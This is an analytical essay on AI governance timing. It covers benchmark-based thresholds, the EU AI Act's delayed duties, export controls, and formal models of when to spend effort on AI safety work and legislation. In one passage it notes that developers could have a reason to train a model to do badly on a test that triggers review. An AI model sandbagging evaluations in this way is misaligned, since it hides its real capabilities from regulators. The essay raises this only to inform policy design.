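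Saturation affects laws differently depending on how they use the benchmark score. Suppose a legislature had required government testing of any model that scored above 50 percent on Cybench, when success rates were still about 5 percent. The law would have flagged its first model within about two years, and it would flag every later model that was at least as good. But smaller and cheaper models would soon start to pass 50 percent too, so the government would have to test more and more models. Saturation would be a bigger problem for a law that imposed stricter duties at each higher score. Once every leading model scored above 95 percent, that law would treat a model that barely reached that level the same as one that was years ahead.

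Attaching duties to a score also changes developers' incentives. Developers now advertise high scores, but if a high score meant a six-month review, a company would have a reason to enter a weaker version of its model or train the model to do badly on that test. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* starts from the principle that measures get worse once people have a reason to manipulate them. The usual response is to replace each failing test with a better one, which leaves regulators always trying to catch up. The article suggests designing oversight that can detect when its measures fail. This is good advice, but a regulator who follows it still needs new tests.

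A combined scale like Ho and colleagues' should outlast any single test, because researchers can add harder tests as AI models reach top scores on the old ones. In simulations, the scale took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of progress. When the speed hadn't changed, it gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. Such evidence is good enough to prompt questions from officials, but a law that imposed expensive duties based on it wouldn't last long.

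In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies base limits on another measure, "pretraining loss", which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Unlike a test, loss has no top score for models to reach. But it doesn't reflect what developers add in the second stage, when they teach the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, while warning that loss has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

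### The EU AI Act

Some parts of a statute go out of date sooner than others. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft classified AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses, imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and placed few requirements on the rest. A chatbot has no single intended use, since it can screen job applicants, write poems or explain chemistry. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide from its research service, describes how the member states and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The final text was published in July 2024.

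The draft's central idea had therefore become inadequate in less than two years, but legislators fixed it before the draft became law. If the EU had legislated faster, it might have passed an AI law with no provisions on the most important kind of AI.

The next problem was putting the law into practice. Companies with high-risk systems can show that they comply by following official technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write these by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished.

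So the EU postponed the duties. The European Parliament (2026) approved an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the member states gave final approval by the end of the month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, the date on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the duties would have begun (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

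| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Final start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The last rules will thus take effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed them. The EU postponed the oldest part of the law, on high-risk uses, but kept to its schedule for the newest part, on general-purpose models. The postponement was due in large part to unfinished standards, and new technology hadn't made the rules on hiring software obsolete.

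Critics disagree about whether the text itself is sound, though they discuss different chapters and could both be right. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the EU only gave itself more time when it could have fixed this. The CEPS article, on powerful models that anyone can download, finds that the existing text mostly covers them but argues that Europe lacks people who can test them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to spend weeks petitioning Anthropic for access to Mythos. On either view, Europe wasn't ready to use the text, despite having it years in advance.

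### What lasts longer

The best evidence that trained staff keep their value comes from Britain. In 2023 the government set up a group to evaluate advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. In 2026 the institute tested a preview of Mythos and found that it could complete expert-level hacking tasks more than 70 percent of the time. Developers had released several generations of models since the group started, and its tests had changed with them. The US institute founded in 2023, now CAISI, also outlasted Biden's executive order. These are only two offices, and neither shows what happens when experienced testers leave for companies that can pay them much more.

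Legal authority can last longer than the rules officials make with it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to fall just within the limits and kept selling them there. A year later the department restricted those chips too, with a new rule that took effect less than a week after it was announced. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of any further redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The original limits had worked as intended for about a year at most, but the department still had its full power to set new ones. Few regulators can move so quickly, because most US agencies have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and then wait at least 30 days, unless they can justify an exception.

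Legal authority can also lapse for political reasons. Biden's reporting requirement ended because the other party had won an election, regardless of the requirement's technical quality. A statute is less vulnerable to a change of government than an executive order, though harder to get.

Reporting channels probably go out of date slowly, but this is mostly a judgement, since nobody has measured how useful they remain. A phone number that people can call when an AI system causes harm shouldn't become obsolete because training methods improve. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend building up reporting and whistleblower protection early, partly because institutions take so long to create, and that sounds right. But a channel can depend on a definition that goes out of date sooner. SB 53 requires incident reports from developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the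 10^26 threshold for training compute. If efficient companies stay under the threshold, the reporting office may receive no reports from them, even if it is well run.

Concepts probably last longest, though there is even less evidence about them. Collingridge published his dilemma in 1980, and people still use it to discuss AI, but ideas that lasted are easier to remember than ideas that didn't. The concept of "frontier AI", which governments and companies adopted in 2023, may not last. Winter and Bullock point out that the term roughly means highly capable models that could seriously endanger the public, and that less capable models might do so too. This is more likely now that small models can do things that only the largest could do in 2023.

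### Does an ageing law still protect people?

Some advocates accept that an AI law will go out of date and want one anyway. They say a law that prevents a disaster in its first few years has served its purpose, even if it is obsolete by the time of the next disaster. They also don't expect waiting to produce a more durable law, since AI is changing faster each year. Legislators can also use the law to create an office that keeps its thresholds up to date.

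Whether the early protection is worth having depends on how quickly the law's benefit fades and how long the law stays in force. Suppose a law costs 1 unit a year to comply with, its benefit halves every year, and it lasts ten years. Its total benefit is about twice the first year's, so the law is worth passing only if the first-year benefit is at least about 5 units. If the benefit halves every three years instead, about 2.3 units is enough. If it halves every year but the legislature repeals the law after three years, about 1.7 is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people disagree. Those who think an AI law might prevent a catastrophe put the starting benefit so high that the rate at which it fades hardly matters, while those who expect modest benefits have good reason to worry about a law that will never be repealed.

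An old law can also make a new one harder to pass if legislators think they have already dealt with the problem. The calculation doesn't include this drawback, and advocates tend to leave it out too.

Waiting sometimes helps. The chapter on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act is surely better for having been written after ChatGPT came out. Waiting helps when there is something specific to learn and a fair chance of learning it soon. It is much less useful as a general policy, because new models will keep coming.

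*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, rejects the aim of making laws that can survive new technology. It argues that rapid change doesn't call for rapid lawmaking, and that laws harming the future is a bigger concern than laws going out of date. The supercomputer controls support this view, since they burdened American exporters for years after they had stopped doing much for security. The argument is strongest against detailed rules about how to build or sell a technology. It is weaker against a duty to report accidents, which costs companies little and would give legislators better grounds for any decision not to act.

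Offices assigned to update rules have a mixed record. US officials repeatedly updated the supercomputer limit but took years to give up a measure that clusters had made meaningless. An office whose job is to adjust a number can easily keep adjusting it without asking whether it measures the right thing. Winter and Bullock recommend regular reviews of whether a rule still serves its purpose, but admit that US agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. California will review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, though the reviewers can only recommend changes to the legislature.

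The European Commission has stronger powers. It can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, add other indicators of what a model can do, and designate a dangerous model however little computing went into it. To use that last power well, its AI Office has to recognise such a model when it appears. In June 2026, CEPS was still calling for an office that could test hacking abilities without relying on developers' reports.

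## What do formal models say about the split?

A good split depends on more than one number, including the half-life of preparatory work. A few philosophers and economists have written models that combine several of these numbers. Most of the models are about when to do AI safety research or when to spend charitable money, so their results need some adapting before they apply to laws.

### Work that gains from an early start

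In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, on when to work on reducing existential risks, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The essay has no equations, but later models use several of its ideas.

Ord's main reason for doing the work later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind matters, that the real problem was in policy, or that companies would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

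Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a large, misdirected effort early wastes less of it. Training people early gives them more years to use their skills. An hour spent recruiting can bring in many more hours later, and Ord guessed that such work might be worth ten times as much if people did it early.

Some tasks also have to be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so extra workers can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this point, since the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. NIST's eight-year search for new encryption suggests the head start can be much longer.

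Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting the course and on building up money, advocates and political influence, which they could later use for whatever turned out to matter. They would leave most specific research until after that. He allowed for some earlier research, because a field with no concrete results has trouble attracting academics or donors.

The advice depended on the forecasts of the time. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so it seemed 25 to 35 years away. Many forecasters now expect such systems much sooner, so Ord's reasoning would support putting more effort into specific work than it did in 2014.

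### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) expresses part of this argument in equations. It compares the value of a little extra safety work in two cases, one where human-level AI arrives within 20 years (case S) and one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years (case L). The value of the extra work, v, is the probability p that the case comes true multiplied by the chance m that the extra work solves the problem.

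Estimating m requires an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, it might take 10 person-years, or 100, or 1,000, and each may seem about equally likely. Going from 10 person-years to 100 then adds as much chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, r, and one more person-year adds an amount proportional to 1/r. Work done today may also turn out to be partly beside the point, so Cotton-Barratt multiplies by its relevance, n. That makes m proportional to n/r, and the comparison becomes

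v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The ratio of resources is inverted because more total work makes each extra unit worth less. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and each of the other ratios received five estimates.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
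| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, v(S)/v(L) is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Although the early case is much less likely, extra work for it is about three times as valuable because so few people will have had time to work on it.

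This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes the opposite, that each problem attracts work in proportion to the work it has already received, so the total grows exponentially. If someone raises the total so far by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1 percent adds the same chance of success whether the problem has to be solved in 10 years or in 50. What matters is how large a percentage one person-year is, and that is proportional to 1/h, where h is the work done so far. So

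v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so the answer reverses and work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

The result depends much more on the individual estimates than on the choice of model. Multiplying all the lowest estimates in the direct model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might be enough to change the recommendation. The paper still concluded that the two cases were of broadly similar value and that the early one deserved somewhat more attention, but warned that this depended considerably on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

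Putting the average value of r into the formula can greatly understate the value of extra work. The formula uses the average of 1/r, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose a problem will receive either 10 or 1,000 person-years of work, with equal chances. The average is 505, and 1/505 is about 0.002. But the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000 is about 0.05, roughly 25 times as much. Almost all of that higher value comes from the chance that few others will work on the problem.

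The median of 0.22 looks out of date, since "soon" meant by about 2035. Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely would replace it with 1, which gives 15 in the direct model and 3 in the growth model. Both results would favour the early case, if the other estimates still held.

The direct model is harder to apply to policy windows. Little work gets done before an early AI arrival because there is little time, but an open window attracts people who previously ignored the subject. If a later window would get no more help than the present one, the resource ratio falls from 10 to 1, and the original medians give 0.33, which favours the later window. A planner would have to count the people already working on the bill, which is easier than forecasting AI.

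### Spending now or saving

Unlike a month of a lawyer's time, money can be saved for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI's development, and how much to invest. Influence includes personal connections and laws. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AI turns out well, whenever it arrives.

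In this model, research and influence are stocks that grow with spending and lose value over time. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind. Research loses about 3 percent of its value a year, which gives it a half-life of about 23 years. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2 percent as much.

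Ord listed political influence among the flexible resources worth building early. If influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, less than a tenth of it would be left after ten years. Ord's view is compatible with this decay if early influence helps to win more, as Cook and Corlouer assume, but anyone who builds influence early has to keep maintaining it.

In the model, the best plans spent 5 to 35 percent of the money each year, when funders were spending at most 3 percent. The highest rate was for a funder who expected AI by about 2030 and thought making it safe would be hard. The best plans split spending roughly equally between research and influence. They seldom saved for a late arrival when an early one was more likely, but they sometimes bet on an early arrival even when it was less likely. This was especially so when research was a poor substitute for influence and influence faded quickly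 or soon became expensive.

These results are rough. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook reported spending "at least five minutes" on each estimate, sometimes no more. The model also assumes that spending can't change when AI arrives, so it leaves out any law that slows AI down. In a similar model from the forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate was never above 5 percent a year, even if AI was coming soon.

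Saving money for later also carries the risk of losing it. Cook and Corlouer estimated that sympathetic donors had $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

### Different timelines for different people

The best timeline to plan for may depend on what a person has to offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note that the research group describes as rough, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A planner should multiply the probability of each world by the leverage of work in it, but the note estimates only the leverage.

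Work to prevent AI systems from taking control from humans has more leverage the more it lowers that risk and the better the future would be if humans stayed in control. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator or a pandemic then ruins the future.

Two Forethought researchers separately estimated this second part by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other disasters. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their numbers are far apart, but both expected the future to be better in the 2035 case, by 29 and 54 percent. So lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

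Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test, so they should concentrate on the next few years. Funders probably don't pass it, because new organisations can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, so they should plan for a date closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should look more than ten years ahead, when Forethought expects a takeover to be less likely to undo their work.

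The relative likelihood of the timelines can still reverse this advice. Suppose an experienced official could lower the risk by 2 points in the 2027 case and 1 point in the 2035 case. Leverage is then about 1.3 to 1.5 times higher for 2027, but 2035 is still the better focus if the official thinks it is twice as likely. Forethought also admits that its estimates could easily have favored a different timeline if made on another day. The distinction between workers and funders seems more reliable than the numbers because it depends mostly on how long hiring takes.

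Planning for a short timeline differs from working on an open policy window. A bill with a long lead time may be more useful to someone who expects a dangerous capability in 2030 than to someone who expects it next year.

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) considers how a whole community should divide its effort when nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Ord recommends hedging by putting more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. Specialists in AI risk may do too much of it and may have started betting on an early date, though Ord says it is hard to know everything they are working on.

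Ord's example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its value. If it was twice as valuable as the best quick project, it is still 1.6 times as valuable. Early work also has the advantage that fewer people are doing it now than will be later, and Ord thinks this can matter more than the 20 percent loss. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for both effects.

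Ord's evidence for slow work includes the field of AI governance itself. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field when Ord met him about ten years earlier, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. This shows that a long project can succeed, but a list of successes leaves out the fields and books that failed.

The essay also argues that if AI may arrive late, people working on current bills have less reason to compromise their values to please whoever is in office, and more reason to avoid claims that will look foolish in ten years.

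### When waiting pays

Economists who study learning often find that it is better to go slowly with a risky technology. In the best-known model of AI, this is nearly an argument against postponing laws. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

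In their numerical example, an industry should switch only when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

O and N are the industry's yearly output with the old and new technologies, so the left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. The bracket is what the industry would then lose for good. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

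Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent, set λ at 0.05, η at one half and ρ at 4 percent, and give the two technologies equal initial quality. Switching gains nothing at first, so every industry should wait. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, then after 20 years without a disaster N is 12.7 percent higher than O and μ has fallen to 8.4 percent. An industry where δ is 1 should then switch, because its expected loss is 10.5 percent of O, while one where δ is 2 should keep waiting, because its expected loss is 27.5 percent. The last industries switch after about 40 years.

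Waiting is worthwhile when the possible harm is large and hard to undo, and when we can learn over time whether it is coming. If every industry could always switch back, η would be zero, and each should switch as soon as the new technology was better. Faster growth in the technology can also justify waiting longer, because the possible harm grows with it. If the technology grows 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

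In this model, companies should delay using the technology. They bear only part of the damage it causes, so they adopt it too early unless a government stops them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough. Such a rule has to exist before those industries adopt the technology, so the model supports passing a law early.

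The result depends on people being able to learn without using the technology. In a model by Joshua Gans, another economist, people learn by using it, which generally favours faster adoption. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning. It shows that a government that doesn't know what a company has learned, or exactly what the company wants, can get the best guaranteed result by limiting how fast the company expands the technology and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Slowing down preserves the option of stopping and can also give people time to build institutions and safeguards.

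The SAFE AI Act's proposal to let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow is a rough real-world version of the model. In the model, the government can always see how far the technology has advanced and learns from it, but in practice someone would first have to prepare good tests.

Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of legal rules, summarise an earlier model of when to make a law. In this model, legislators should wait to the extent that they can't recover the resources spent on making the law, the future is getting clearer, the law will be more valuable later, and its immediate benefits are small. Laws on advanced AI meet some of these conditions, but the future may not be getting any clearer.

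*The Virtues of Hesitation* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2015) analyzes how long to put off an expensive precaution against a possible harm. Delay saves money for certain but risks being caught unprepared. The best time to act is when the monthly probability of the harm is rising and reaches the monthly saving divided by the extra loss from being unprepared. If delay saves $1 million a month and being unprepared would cost an extra $50 million, the threshold is 2 percent a month. Applying the rule requires estimating monthly probabilities of this size, which is beyond most forecasts of AI.

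Some precautions also build up over time, which is a reason to start them before the danger peaks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between improving its AI, researching safety and serving customers during 18 months of very fast progress. Safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so it is usually better to do more of the research near the beginning. Doing so with computing power taken from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The starting figures are assumptions, and the advice can change if safety research becomes more productive fast enough, which is an example of the nearsightedness Ord describes.

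*Dynamic Agenda Setting* (Chen and Eraslan, 2017) models a legislature that has time for only one issue in each of two periods. A strong governing party can pass whatever it likes, but a weak one can pass only what leaves the opposition no worse off than the existing policy does. A party that expects to get weaker may "seize the moment" and deal with an issue that isn't its most urgent, because it may not get another chance. Chen and Eraslan explain President Obama's push for health reform during an economic crisis this way. A party that expects to get stronger may save its most urgent issue for later.

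The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 will be weak in this sense, because they will need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. If they expect to win the presidency in 2028, the model gives them a reason to leave AI until 2029. Chen and Eraslan account for the harm of keeping the old policy until then, but AI could make that harm far larger than in any of their examples. They also assume that a legislature can't return to an issue once it has dealt with it. That assumption is too strict, though the 40-year history of the email rule suggests not by much.

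### A worked split

None of these models divides a budget between an open policy window and preparation for the next one, but a few assumptions are enough to build a model that does. The example below is new and its inputs are invented, so it can show how the quantities interact but not what the right split is.

Suppose that later windows open at random, once every four years on average, so their rate L is 0.25 a year. Preparation can also become unusable at any time, at a rate d equal to ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by its half-life. For a half-life of two years, d is 0.35. The preparation pays off if a window opens before it becomes unusable, and the chance of that is

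s = L/(L + d)

This is also the share of the preparation's value that a planner can expect to keep. It is 0.42 for a half-life of two years and 0.78 for ten years.

Now let w be the share of effort that goes to the open window. With logarithmic returns, and with equal stakes and odds of success in both windows, the total benefit is ln(w) + s × ln(1 − w). The best split is the one where a little more effort would add the same benefit on either side, which means 1/w = s/(1 − w), or

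w = 1/(1 + s)

The open window gets 70 percent of the effort if preparation has a half-life of two years, and 56 percent if it has a half-life of ten. If the later law matters k times as much, s becomes k × s in the formula. A later law that matters twice as much lowers the open window's share to 54 percent with the two-year half-life and 39 percent with the ten-year one.

| Average wait for a later window | Half-life of preparation | Share of value that survives (s) | Open window's share, equal stakes | Open window's share, later law matters twice as much |
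|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 0.59 | 63% | 46% |
| 2 years | 10 years | 0.88 | 53% | 36% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.42 | 70% | 54% |
| 4 years | 10 years | 0.78 | 56% | 39% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 0.22 | 82% | 69% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 0.59 | 63% | 46% |

Only the ratio of the half-life to the average wait matters, so the top and bottom rows are the same. With equal stakes, the open window always gets at least half the effort, because work on it can't go out of date before it is used.

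The odds of success can easily matter more than the half-life. In September 2026, congressional leaders had no plans for a vote. If a law had been ten times as likely to pass in a later window as it was then, k would have been 10 and, with a two-year half-life, the open window's share would have fallen from 70 to 19 percent.

Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years makes little difference. Spread evenly, it is a rate of about 0.045 a year. If the arrival of transformative AI made all preparation useless, that rate would be added to d, and the shares of 70 and 56 percent would rise only to 72 and 59 percent. Its arrival might instead open the window that people had prepared for, and then the shares would fall.

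Moderate mistakes do little harm in this example. If the right share is 70 percent and a group chooses 56, it loses as much as if it had split its effort perfectly with a budget about 4 percent smaller. If it puts 95 percent into the open window, the equivalent loss is about 27 percent of the budget. This larger loss is partly due to the logarithm, which makes the first few hours of any kind of work extremely valuable, so the best split always includes some of each kind.

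Partial progress toward passing a law may achieve little. A bill that is ten votes short changes nothing, and half a coalition may be little better than none. For this reason, Cook and Corlouer used an S-shaped curve, in which returns to effort are small at first, large in the middle and small again near the end. Dividing effort evenly can then leave both projects too small to succeed, and a group might do better to finish one.

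The formula also assumes that preparation either works or doesn't. A model law might instead lose value gradually, so that ten months' work is eventually worth only five. With logarithmic returns, halving any amount of work reduces the payoff by the same amount, so the decay would no longer affect the split. If the stakes and odds were equal, the split would be 50:50 for any half-life.

If preparation also helped with the current bill, it would deserve a larger share of effort. Suppose an hour spent on a costing study helps the current bill as much as 0.3 hours of lobbying, and keeps its full value for later. The open window's share then falls from 70 to 58 percent for a half-life of two years, and from 56 to 37 percent for a half-life of ten. Work on a failed bill can also be useful later, which would raise the open window's share.

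The example ignores that passing a law now can change what is possible later. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, model today's agreement as the starting point for tomorrow's bargaining. They find that whoever sets the agenda should hold back when those with power to propose and block later changes will probably agree with each other, whether for or against reform. A weak AI law could be a first step towards a stronger one, or could satisfy just enough people to prevent it.

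The example also assumes that a law passed now keeps its full value. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2017) models laws that lose value as the world changes. If an AI law passed this year would be half as useful by the time the next window opened, the later law would matter relatively more, so the open window should get less effort.

All these percentages describe everyone's combined effort. If 95 percent of the people who want a law are already working on the current bill and the right share is 70 percent, a group of ten should put all ten people on preparing for the next window, rather than seven on the bill, unless other groups notice the same gap and move at the same time.

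## Which work is useful whether capabilities arrive early or late?

Advocates who use an open policy window to give the government better information and better testers get something passed now and also prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, built a strategy on this idea in their essay *Radical Optionality* (April 2026). They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly improving their ability to regulate later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, presented this strategy as a third way between regulating AI and leaving it alone.

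The published essay makes four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight eventually.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

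In an online preview, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The essay omits this premise, so people who expect the opposite can also accept the argument, though it still says that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

The fourth assumption matters most for deciding how to divide effort, and it is well supported. NIST took eight years to choose new encryption, and Europe's standards bodies still haven't finished the AI standards that were due to the Commission in April 2025.

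### What governments would build now

Most of the essay's measures give the government information. Reporting duties require companies to send an agency sensitive details, such as safety test results. Transparency duties require them to publish material that is less sensitive so that outsiders can check it. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump repealed the executive order behind it.

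Whistleblower protection helps when a company doesn't report a danger. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. Other employees in California are protected when they report illegal conduct, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. A bill from Senator Charles Grassley would protect people who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

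Winter and Bullock also want governments to test models themselves, subsidise independent testers, and hire more experts than current work requires so that some are available in an emergency. They propose detailed voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, and agencies could make these standards a condition of federal contracts. Delaying the release of a dangerous model achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen it.

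They would also postpone overriding state laws until Congress has decided what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistaken ban on state rules could last a long time.

### Do other planners choose the same measures?

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh describes four possible futures. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year over China and spends it on safety research. In Plan C, companies lead the race, but some of them worry about safety and try to save time for it. In Plan D, the companies simply race. Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest but also the least likely, and looks for steps that would make it easier to achieve without doing much harm in the other three.

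The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with more than 40 proposals for Europe. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators judged each proposal in five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. They kept the 20 that did well in all five.

| Subject | Winter and Bullock | Marsh | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Hire more than current work needs | Hire, especially for the White House and Commerce Department | Hire at close to industry pay |
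| Understanding advanced AI | Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and testing | A joint committee of Congress that can issue subpoenas | Publicly funded safety research |
| Security against theft | Set standards now | Unsure whether more security helps | Build a high-security data centre |
| International cooperation | Share test results with allies | Register AI chips and prepare to limit what data centres can do | Develop tools to check compliance |

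All three lists include hiring technical staff, which is some evidence in favour of doing it. But the groups share many assumptions about AI, and none of them tested its proposals against anything other than its own judgement.

Winter and Bullock think governments should help companies protect their models as soon as possible, but Marsh worries that very secure data centres would make it easier to develop a powerful AI in secret. A company that expects rivals to steal its models also has less reason to race ahead. So a measure may seem useful on any timeline only to people with a particular view of the danger.

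Marsh's chip proposals are closer to insurance. The government would record who owns large AI chips and where they are. It would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, because companies would fight any agreement that made them shut down their main source of revenue. Fitting the equipment would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors. Most of this work would be wasted if there were never an agreement with China. But it would cost little compared with what an agreement might achieve, and it gets harder every year as the number of chips grows.

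CFG's list is harder for a small group to use. It includes unifying Europe's capital markets, which CFG rates as very urgent, politically difficult and hard to carry out. CFG also warns against picking only some of the 20 options, because many depend on each other. That may be reasonable advice for the European Union, but an organisation with ten staff has to choose among them. A separate CFG analysis, *The closing window for AI governance*, reduces what governments need to technical expertise, faster policymaking and better foresight, which is a more manageable starting point.

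### Laws that can change

Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly, so Winter and Bullock want laws that officials can adjust. One way is to let an agency set the number, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission can adopt a new figure, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

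California's SB 1047 shows how a threshold written into law can become outdated. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the gap was smaller than it looks, but correcting the threshold would still have required a new law. An earlier version of the bill had a definition that officials could update more easily. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups, and a number that officials could change at any time would have reassured them less.

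A review clause requires someone to check whether a rule still works, as California will do each year with SB 53's definitions. A sunset clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses are useful for powers that people fear the government will abuse, but they can also remove a law that nearly everyone wants. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It had broad support, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025. A similar gap could badly damage an AI reporting system that depends on companies' trust.

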